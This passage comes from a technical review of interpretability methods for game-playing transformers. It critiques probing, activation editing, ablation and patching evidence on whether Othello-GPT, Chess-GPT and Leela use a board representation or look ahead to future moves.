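Their cosine similarity is zero, even though changing s in the early layer would have changed u and therefore the move. By the last layer, the model may have finished using the board. A similar limit explains why the rotation that Chawla and colleagues applied to Othello activations failed at the last layer. A change there can alter only how activations become moves, not the earlier computation.

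The last layer may also be a poor place to probe for the board state. Karvonen found that probe accuracy for the 8-layer Chess-GPT peaked at layer 6, and Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe for Othello-GPT had an error rate nearly three times as high after layer 8 as after layer 7. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that information about good moves can disappear too, as a chess network often reached the solution to a puzzle at an intermediate layer and then lost it before the output.

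But networks don't always discard the board. Cao and colleagues measured probe accuracies of 99.40, 99.48 and 99.43 percent after the last three layers of Othello-GPT. In most of the jointly trained chess models, the board was also almost perfectly readable at the last layer, so a discarded board can't explain why their illegal moves disagreed with the decoded one. But joint training rewards a network for writing the board at the last layer, whether or not it used that board to choose a move. This may be why joint training hardly made the models more reliable. For next-token models trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move attack succeeded in 97.2 percent of games without joint training and 97.6 percent with it.

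The separately trained probes have other weaknesses. They label pieces as white or black instead of mine or theirs, and they are biased towards reporting empty squares. The Lichess probe read 97.0 percent of all squares correctly, but only 91.8 percent of the squares that held a piece or that it reported as occupied. Giving those squares up to 20 times more weight in training improved this figure only slightly and didn't change how the probe attack worked.

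The results support the narrower conclusion that the last step from activations to moves makes little use of the directions these probes read. They don't rule out that earlier layers use the board, and Davis and colleagues, among others, have changed chess models' moves by editing the encoded board in those layers.

### Checking an error with two more probes

Researchers can use split-half testing to examine a probe's mistakes even when the model plays only legal moves. In Othello, they would first find the squares that the original probe misreads on a set of test games. They would then split the training games in half, train a new probe on each half, and apply both new probes to the same squares.

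If both new probes give the correct label, the original mistake probably came from the games used to train the original probe. If both repeat the wrong label, the activations contain a stable pattern that leads to it, which could be a model error. If the new probes disagree, the original label may have been arbitrary because the activations contained no clear signal.

An experiment from August 2026 applied this test to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose language model rather than a game-playing one. The model read records of login sessions in which three failed attempts locked an account. The records never stated whether the account was locked, so the model had to infer this from the order of events. A linear probe identified the session's state, one of six, 88.6 percent of the time, but it often confused accounts that had two failed attempts with locked ones.

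Two new probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed on only 34 percent of the cases the original probe had got wrong, although the original probe's confidence in those wrong answers was 79 to 93 percent. The experimenters concluded that the model had stored no count of failed attempts, rather than a wrong one, and that the probe's answers were guesses.

Two probes that guess at random between two labels will agree half of the time, so the 34 percent agreement rate is low. Another result, however, suggests that the mistakes were not pure guesswork. The original probe recognised the state with two failures 82 percent of the time immediately after the second failure, but only 10 percent of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly reported a locked account. If the activations lead probes towards "locked" this consistently, two new probes should often make the same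 mistake, so the low agreement rate is hard to reconcile with this result.

Even high agreement between two probes wouldn't prove that the model made an error, because probes of the same kind can share a bias. Two linear black/white probes for Othello-GPT would probably rely on the same weak clue to a disc's colour, and so make many of the same mistakes. A researcher might conclude that the network had those discs wrong, although a mine/theirs probe could read them correctly. Two chess probes biased towards predicting empty squares could miss the same piece.

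Disagreement shows only that this kind of probe finds no stable signal at this layer. A nonlinear probe, different labels or another layer might reveal one.

Work on language models shows why probes used to check each other should differ in more than their training data. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested whether gpt-4o makes the same mistakes when asked for the same information in different ways. Its mistakes were consistent across wordings and languages, but often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Two nearly identical probes may likewise agree because they are so similar. A stronger check for Othello-GPT would compare a black/white probe with a mine/theirs probe, using whose turn it is to convert the second probe's output to colours. Where the two disagree about a square, the check would then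 test which reading the model's moves fit.

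## Whether the model uses the board that the probe reads

Balogh and Jelasity's attack raised doubts about whether chess models use the board that a probe reads, but they only compared the probes' mistakes with the models' mistakes. A more direct test is to change the encoded board and check whether the model's moves change to match.

### How an edit test works

An edit test starts with a game, a square and a new content for that square. Researchers first record the model's predicted moves. They then run the model on the same game again, and partway through the computation they replace the activations x with

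x' = x + αp

where p is the probe's direction for the new content and α is the strength of the edit. The model still receives the original list of moves. If it uses the encoded board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

In the earlier game C5, C6, pushing the activations towards "D5 is mine" should turn that disc black. The model's predictions should then make D6 less likely and B7 and F3 more likely, while C7, E3 and F4 stay likely. Random damage to the network would hardly ever produce this pattern, so a successful edit is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board than a general drop in performance would be.

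To score an edit, Li and colleagues take the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Each illegal move in this list counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from it. In the example, N is 5, and an unedited model would list C7, D6, E3, F4 and some fifth move. If the fifth is neither B7 nor F3, the list contains two illegal moves and misses two legal ones, which makes four errors. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so errors always come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per case therefore means the model listed exactly the right moves in at least 94 percent of cases.

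### Edits in Othello and chess networks

Li and colleagues ran the first of these tests on Othello-GPT in 2022, using their nonlinear probe. Because such a probe has no single direction for a label, they calculated which small change to the activations would bring the probe's reading closest to the edited board, made it, and repeated the process. They edited only the vector for the latest move, starting at a chosen layer and editing again after each later one. A year later, Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results by adding the linear probe's direction at each layer.

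| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit a position after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
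| Undo a flip made by the latest move (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Legal play can never produce the unreachable boards, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them from its training games. In late positions, Othello-GPT sometimes computes the legal moves before the probe can read the whole board. The edits still worked there, so the network uses the board in those positions even if it also has shortcuts.

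For the last row, Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction that marks a disc as just flipped. This removed 71 percent of the errors, while pushing a disc towards "mine" or "theirs" removed 96 percent. The network evidently uses its record of recent flips, but that record alone doesn't determine what it treats as the current board.

Karvonen adapted the test to Chess-GPT by removing a piece. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five moves. The table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal.

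| Network | Board without the piece: no edit | Board without the piece: edited | Original board: no edit | Original board: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 99.8 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 85.4 |

About 41 percent of the unedited networks' moves were legal on the board without the piece, because these networks sometimes chose a different piece anyway. After the edit, a network could also score well just by not moving the deleted piece, without treating its square as empty. The columns for the original board show that the edited networks did more than this. In the 16-layer network, 92.0 percent of moves were legal without the piece, but only 85.4 percent were legal with it. At least 6.6 percent were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the square where a pawn had stood.

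Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on their 12-layer chess network, with nearly 500,000 edits. They report success rates of 88 percent for linear probes and 41 percent for probes built on sparse autoencoders, but these figures are the average share of the network's probability that falls on legal continuations once the piece is gone.

The unedited network already put 41.0 percent of its probability on those continuations, so the autoencoder edits achieved almost nothing, while the linear edits closed about four fifths of the gap between 41 and 100 percent. The best autoencoder probe still read 88 percent of squares correctly, so one could hardly have predicted from its accuracy that its edits would fail.

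Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe's. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75 percent of the time with these random edits, compared with 0.05 percent with the linear probe's edits. Unlike a comparison with no edit, this test shows that the edit's direction matters, not only its size.

Davis and colleagues' approach can change several squares at once. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8 percent of its probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. They then edited the black pawns to stand on d7 and e5, which blocks the e4 pawn and leaves it nothing to capture. After the edit, the network gave 76 percent to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn.

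### Why the best layer for reading is not the best for editing

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer chess network one layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on the board without the piece, and the difference from the unedited network's 41.0 percent. Layer numbers start at one.

| Layer edited | Legal moves (%) | Difference from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
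| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

Editing the first two layers was worse than doing nothing, so those edits damaged the network instead of changing its representation of the board. Editing the last layer made almost no difference. Editing worked best at the fifth layer, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6, which is the seventh layer if Karvonen counted from zero there, as in the caption to the edit results.

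Other studies found the same mismatch. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was most accurate at layer 7, but their edits worked best when they started at layer 4. Davis and colleagues' linear probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8 of 12, but they report in the January 2026 preprint of their study that edits worked best at earlier layers, and that editing deeper layers made it harder for the network to produce valid moves. They conclude that a probe's accuracy can't predict how well edits made with it will work.

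Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and also edited one layer at a time. They took two possible next moves from the same position, changed the activations after one move to match the board after the other, and compared the resulting predictions. In their 8-layer network, edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probe there classified 99.5 percent of squares correctly.

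The mismatch arises because the probe's accuracy at a layer depends on how much of the board the network has worked out by then, while the effect of an edit depends on how much computation follows it. Li and colleagues explain their own results this way. Early layers do not yet have a reliable board to edit, and a late edit leaves the network too few layers to work out new legal moves.

A researcher who edits the layer where the probe is most accurate could therefore badly underestimate how much the model uses the board. In Karvonen's network, an edit at the fifth layer closes 75 percent of the gap between the unedited rate and 100 percent, compared with 27 percent for an edit at the seventh. A better method is to choose the layer by trying edits on one set of positions and then measure the effect on another.

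The strength of the edit needs the same precaution. When Karvonen searched for a strength that worked in each position, about 98 percent of the moves were legal, but this is an upper bound because the choice of strength depended on the result. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that the strength should fall exponentially as the game gets longer to keep the output valid. With a fixed strength, a network might appear to stop using the board late in the game only because the edit was too strong for that stage.

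Hazineh and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a one-layer network encodes the board without using it. The network's top prediction was legal about 95 percent of the time and a linear probe could read its board, but edits did not change its moves as predicted. However, their probes appear to read the activations after each layer. After the only layer, just the final step from activations to moves remains, so editing them can't test whether the layer itself used the board. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did.

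An edit can also fail because later layers undo it. In one game, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and the next layer flipped it back. The change held only after they repeated the edit at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that the network may still use information written by earlier layers, or may repair the change. A failed edit at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the board.

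When the edit is repeated up to the last layer, the late edits might change the predicted moves directly rather than through the model's representation of the board. This is unlikely, because edits to the last layer alone had little or no effect.

### Removing the board instead of changing it

A successful edit shows that the probe's direction can steer the model's moves, but not that the model needs that direction, because the network may also store the same information elsewhere. To test whether the model needs it, researchers delete whatever the activations contain along the probe's directions and measure any drop in the model's performance.

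*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) includes a partial test of this kind on the activations after layer 5. A linear probe needs two directions to tell "mine", "theirs" and "empty" apart on a square. Singh and colleagues removed both directions and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, and they concluded that the network has only one representation of the board.

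The 33 percent is suspiciously low. About 47 percent of squares are empty, so a probe with no information should be able to beat 33 percent on ordinary games by always answering "empty". Singh and colleagues may have given the three labels equal weight, in which case 33 percent is chance level. Otherwise, the new probe probably failed to train properly, and its low score would be weak evidence about what was left in the activations.

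Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information. Suppose a network stores a fact y twice, so its activations are h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads y perfectly from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy, even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never used y.

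Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained to track a simple state, such as how deeply brackets are nested or whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. Accuracy also recovered with new probes when Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used. In a transformer trained on brackets, deleting one direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, while a new probe still read the depth perfectly.

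Jiang's preferred test is to keep deleting directions and training new probes until no linear probe does better than chance. The test then compares the model's performance without those directions to its performance without an equal number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks reorderings of three items, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Repeated deletion removed 78 to 98 percent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while random deletions removed at most 4 percent. Deleting only one direction had therefore made essential information look unused.

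The random comparison is necessary because deleting many directions lowers accuracy even when they are chosen at random. On the bracket task, repeated deletion reached Jiang's limit of 100 directions out of 128, and deleting 100 random ones removed up to 64 percent of the model's accuracy above chance. Even the full procedure removes only linear information. In one network, a new probe's accuracy fell almost to chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task, possibly because it stored the answer in a nonlinear form.

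The Othello test answers part of Jiang's objection. Singh and colleagues ran the check Jiang recommends, deleting both of the probe's directions and training a new probe. The new probe failed, although Jiang's had succeeded. If they trained and scored it properly, no other linear copy of a square's content remained at that layer. But they didn't run the network without those directions to see whether its moves got worse, and they reported no comparison with random directions. The test therefore addresses whether the linear representation is unique, but doesn't establish that the model needs it.

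A full test would delete the two directions for one square, confirm with a new probe that the square's state can no longer be read, and let the network finish its computation. If the network uses those directions, it should make more mistakes on moves that depend on that square than it does after losing two random directions. Deleting the directions for all 64 squares at once would remove up to 128 of the 512 dimensions, so the comparison with random deletions would matter even more.

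In a different experiment, Singh and colleagues did measure the effect on moves. They looked for neurons in Othello-GPT's MLPs that respond when a certain line of three squares makes a move legal, such as a diagonal with an empty square, then an enemy disc, then one of the player's own. They then switched those neurons off. When the move was legal through that line, its probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 5.8 percent of positions, compared with 1.5 percent when the move was legal through a different line. This links particular patterns on the board to particular moves. But the probability usually fell much less, so other parts of the network must also help find these moves.

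### How a successful edit can mislead

A large enough edit can push activations outside the range the network normally produces, and its behaviour there is poor evidence of how it normally works. Davis and colleagues found that weak edits had almost no effect on their network and very strong ones made it output nonsense. They also added activations from six tokens later in the same game, scaled to the same length as the probe's edits. The added vector came from a real position, but the sum blended two positions. Only 55 percent of the network's probability then fell on continuations legal on the original board, and 62 percent on those legal on the later board. A change in output is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the board the probe reads, unless the change matches a specific prediction, as it does when a model switches to the legal moves of an edited board.

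An edit can also change features that the researcher meant to leave alone. If a second probe reads another feature along the direction q, adding αp changes its score by

α × (q · p)

Editing a model's activations along one probe direction leaves the reading along another unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular. Chess-GPT's probe has 64 × 13 = 832 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other. When Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2 from the model's activations, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct.

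Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by penalising changes to the probe's reading of other squares. The edits in this experiment left 0.22 errors per case without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its strength, so the penalty didn't clearly help. It also can't protect features that the probe was never trained to read.

Jiang cites another problem, identified by Aleksandar Makelov and others. An edit can change a model's output through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary play. The output then changes as if the model had used the feature.

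*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows why the choice of control matters. It tests whether a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without search uses information about absolute pins, in which a piece can't move because doing so would expose its own king. A linear probe detected pins far better than probes given the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. Shifting the activations along the average difference between positions with and without a pin also changed the network's evaluations of positions.

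The study then tried a placebo direction for a broader fact, whether an enemy rook, bishop or queen is in line with the king. Every pin requires this alignment, but it can also occur without a pin, for instance when two pieces stand in the way. The placebo direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but a shift along the placebo direction had a larger effect than a shift of the same size along the pin direction.

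The network may still take pins into account, since an enemy piece in line with the king can matter for other reasons, but the size of the effect can't identify pins as the cause. A random direction would be unlikely to reveal this problem because it probably wouldn't correspond to anything the network uses. A suitable placebo for an Othello edit would be an equally strong edit that changes a nearby disc without changing which moves are legal.

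The edits also rarely changed the move that the chess network recommended, though they often moved its estimate into a different range of values. In a hypothetical case, the network gives three moves winning chances of 60, 55 and 40 percent, and an edit lowers each by 10 points. All three estimates may land in new ranges, but the first move is still the best. Showing that the network chose a move because of a pin requires evidence that an edit changes the choice. The board edits in Othello and chess provide stronger evidence of this kind because researchers judged them by the predicted moves. As in the board-edit studies, the probe and the interventions worked best at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters.

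*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a language model that judges whether statements are true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break a probe's direction into separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27 percent of answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading the most, but flipped about 6 percent of answers, compared with 1 percent for random features. A researcher who judged edits by how much they changed the probe's reading would therefore have favoured the features that mattered less to the model.

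An intervention can change a model's moves and still support the wrong explanation. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* reports that earlier interventions on Maia-3, a chess transformer, had suggested that one of its attention heads detects knight forks. Later tests showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. These tests had to use positions where the two explanations predict different results, because under either explanation, disabling the head would make forks less attractive relative to other knight moves.

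## Reading future moves in chess networks

A probe that reads a future move could be much better evidence of planning than one that reads the current board. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on Leela's policy network that predicted with 92 percent accuracy where the player's next piece would land. The strength of this evidence for look-ahead depends on what the probe could have worked out from the current position, and on whether Leela uses the same information to choose its move.

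### The puzzles and the probe

The policy network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A bot that used a slightly smaller version without search reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Leela normally receives recent positions as well as the current one, so the researchers first retrained it to use only the current position.

Each player's turn counts as one move, so the player's next move after the opponent's reply is the third. In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The probe has to predict h4 from Leela's activations on the position before the knight moves.

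Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and picked out hard ones using a network far smaller than Leela, with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves in the solution at most 10 percent probability and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, because no probe could predict the third move if the reply were uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

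The probe starts from the square where the first move lands, which it takes from Leela's own output. It then scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

Here h_y is Leela's 768-number vector for square y, and h_first is the vector for the first move's landing square. U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to 32 numbers, and c is a learned bias. The dot product combines information about two squares, as an attention head does to set how strongly they connect. A second probe of the same form takes the third move's landing square and predicts the square the piece comes from.

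On the 30 percent of puzzles held out for testing, the probe's accuracy for the landing square peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights. The paper's abstract describes the 92 percent as accuracy for the move, but the figure is for the landing square only.

### Interfering with the squares of future moves

To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching. For each puzzle, a program searched for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that made Leela stop choosing the correct move but barely affected the small network's output. The researchers then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed position. They measured the effect on the correct move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p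 is its probability.

At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The baseline was the strongest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the changed one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. It averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. This baseline is strict because it uses the most damaging of about 61 squares in each puzzle.

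In the example, the changed square mattered most in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, helps explain the shift. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights in each position, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so Leela must usually have other ways of using what it stores on the third move's landing square.

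Another experiment comes closer to testing whether Leela computes the consequences of a future move. Many of its attention heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, the researchers took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. If a rook would land on h4, for example, the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to the squares it would attack. They left the connection to the rook's current square intact so that Leela could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

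These averages describe an unusual set of positions. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering, because many solutions begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures. The effects were generally weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ. In those puzzles, the result for L12H12 reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights together did more damage than removing the single weight from the third move's square to the first's. Keeping only the puzzles that Leela solved can also make look-ahead seem more common than it is. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Jenner said the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions.

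### What the probe could infer from the current position

This probe has about 49,000 weights for the landing square, far too few to work out the third move from the bare position. But a trained network gives it facts about the current position that make the task easier. Suppose the vector for h4 encodes that White's rook can move to h4 and that the black king is on the h-file behind a pawn, while the vector for g6 encodes that this pawn could capture on g6. The probe could learn that such a pair of squares often belongs to a solution, even if Leela had never represented the rook's move as part of a plan.

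The 15 percent baseline doesn't exclude this, because a network with random weights doesn't compute simple tactical facts. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that receives those facts, the board and the first move, but no activations. If it reached 80 percent, say, the probe would close 60 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, instead of the 91 percent it closes from a baseline of 15. The small network that filtered the puzzles can't provide this baseline, because the researchers discarded every puzzle in which it gave the third move a probability above 10 percent. It would therefore do badly on the remaining puzzles regardless of what Leela encodes.

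*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested baselines of this kind on a language model, Gemma-4-31B. The model read a description of a small graph with two branches and chose one. Sion then used a probe to predict the state two steps along the branch the model had rejected, and counted a success only if the probe was right in both of two matched versions of the graph. The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5 percent for a classifier that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

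An improved probe for the rejected branch reached 68.8 percent accuracy in exploratory tests, far above random guessing. But each branch had only one state two steps into the graph. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then named the other reached 81.8 percent, so the probe may not have used any information about the rejected branch. Sion then built pairs of graphs in which the rejected branch continued differently but the model's choice and the activations for the candidate labels stayed the same. The probe identified the rejected branch's continuation 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the chosen branch's continuation 75.6 percent of the time.

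A similar test for Leela would use pairs of positions in which the same first move wins but the best third move differs. A probe that had only learned which third move usually follows a sacrifice on g6 would give the same answer for both positions and be wrong in one. The two positions must differ somewhere, so success would not rule out every way of inferring the third move from the current board.

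Patching uses no probe, so reconstruction by a probe can't explain its results. The results show that something stored on the third move's landing square affects Leela's choice, but it may not be a planned move, because patching replaces everything Leela stores for that square.

### Patterns that span several moves

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' blog post presenting the paper argued that all the evidence fits a network that has learned to recognise patterns spanning several moves. Such a network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, White controls g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would also learn that the combination fails if a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network would need information about h4 to recognise the pattern, so patching h4 would damage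 its play even though it never works through the moves.

The commenter argues that the two kinds of network generalise differently. A network that looks ahead can combine what it has learned about how each piece moves to find that the bishop stops the checkmate, even if no training game contained that defence, while a network that matches patterns needs examples of it.

Jenner replied that pattern matching and general algorithms lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, for their mirror image, for any checkmate by a rook, or for still broader cases, becoming more like a general algorithm at each step. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to its attention heads, which seem to do the same thing across a wide range of positions. The commenter answered that the objection holds even without a sharp boundary, as long as some networks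 that clearly match patterns would produce the same results.

They also discussed a possible experiment that would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, leaving one tactical theme out of the checkmate training. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it has learned to choose and recognise the checkmate at the end. Jenner expected checkmate prediction to carry over to a narrow theme even without this if the two tasks shared most of the network, in which case success wouldn't settle whether the network looks ahead.

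The commenter later ran Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Leela found the first move in just over half of them. In the problems that ended in checkmate, it put White's winning chances at only about 40 percent when it found the move, compared with 30 percent when it didn't. A network that had worked out the checkmate should have rated a win as almost certain. Jenner suggested that the problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move without understanding why it worked. The filtering with a small network was meant to prevent this. The test is good evidence that Leela can solve a puzzle without seeing how it ends, but weak evidence about the filtered puzzles.

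The experiment with the piece heads answers the objection better than the probe does, because it interferes with what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached. The experiment still doesn't show that Leela could handle a combination unlike any in its training games.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

A general mechanism for looking ahead should work at more than one distance. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and Cruz calls it "considerably low" for the seventh move, though it was still higher than for a probe on a network with random weights.

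A probe could easily get a weak result like this even if the network did not look ahead. Many long combinations end in an attack on the enemy king, so a probe given only the king's position might beat one that read random activations. The claim that Leela considers the seventh move therefore depends mainly on the patching results, which suggested that this move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

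Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In five-move puzzles, the importance of the fifth move's landing square varied with the pattern of the last three moves.

| Puzzle type | Last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's landing square |
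|---|---|---|
| 11223 | Opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | Player captures the piece that just moved | Weak |

L12H12 responded to the same patterns whether they occurred at moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. This counts against the idea that Leela memorised a separate rule for each distance, and fits Jenner's view that Leela lies somewhere between fixed patterns and a general algorithm. But L12H12 is not a general look-ahead head. It had its largest effect in 112 puzzles, especially those that ended in checkmate. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect.

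Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two first moves. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. Leela therefore seems to hold information about how both lines continue.

However, Leela need not compare the two leading moves before the final step, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 percent, so anything that weakens one of the two automatically strengthens the other. Cruz observed that L12H12 carried information within each line but not between lines, which fits this simpler explanation. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

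### Plans that the network doesn't play

Because Jenner and colleagues kept only solved puzzles, the line their probe read always began with the move Leela played. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles in which the correct line begins with a different move from the one Leela played. Elias Sandmann and colleagues read a move from each layer of the same network by setting the outputs of all later layers to zero and passing the result through Leela's usual final step. They call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but Leela played another.

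They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of the earlier study. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3 percent, Leela instead played a quiet move, one without a capture or check.

An intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck, because the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves and most of these solutions are checks or captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests. The probe found the third move in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved ones. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect on the correct move's log odds.

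The researchers also cut attention head L12H12's connection between the landing squares of the third and first moves. They tested this on forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In these cases, information about later moves was therefore supporting the correct move, even though Leela didn't play it.

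A decoded line is a poor guide to what Leela will do. Leela plays the solution in 73 percent of the puzzles in the two sets combined. That share rises only slightly, to about 76 percent, among puzzles where the probe decodes the third move correctly (0.90 × 23,601 / (0.90 × 23,601 + 0.79 × 8,648)).

Another difficulty is that the probe needs the first move's landing square to predict the third move. In a solved puzzle, Leela's output supplies that square, but in a forgotten puzzle the output usually gives a different one. An observer who didn't already know the solution therefore wouldn't know which square to give the probe. The probe's prediction is best understood as a conditional, "if White moves here, this comes next", which can be accurate whether or not Leela chooses the first move.

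To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of position each layer's top moves lead to. The late layers' moves tended to be safer. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

That figure probably overstates how many hidden solutions the shift restored. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same shift solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so shifting Leela towards attack can help even when there is no solution to restore. The shift led Leela to solve 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but also to fail 129 that it had solved. Success was nearly twice as common where some layer had found the solution, although the correct move may also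 have started closer to first place in those puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave an average of 93.1 percent of its weight to the correct move, so the training target doesn't favor the safer moves.

### Heads and features that resemble plans

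Describing a head by what it does in one kind of position can also mislead, as it did with the supposed fork detector in Maia-3. Switching that head off lowered the network's raw score for a knight fork by an average of 2.78 over 100 forks, while switching off any other head in its layer changed the score by at most 0.14. But on 250 forks by pawns, switching it off changed the score by 0.10. Further tests in August 2026 covered other kinds of knight moves, and the average changes in score are shown here.

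| Knight move | Creates a real threat | Attacks nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| Bad | +0.27 | +0.78 |

A negative number means the head had been raising the move's score, so the head supports good knight moves as well as suppressing pointless ones. A fork of the king and queen is an extreme case of a good attacking move, which explains why the head looked like a fork detector.

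The same could be true of L12H12, which was described as moving information "backward in time" based on forcing puzzles. One could check this with positions that have the same arrangement of squares and pieces but in which the third move is bad or impossible. If L12H12 connected the two squares just as strongly there, it would be responding to the arrangement rather than to a promising future move.

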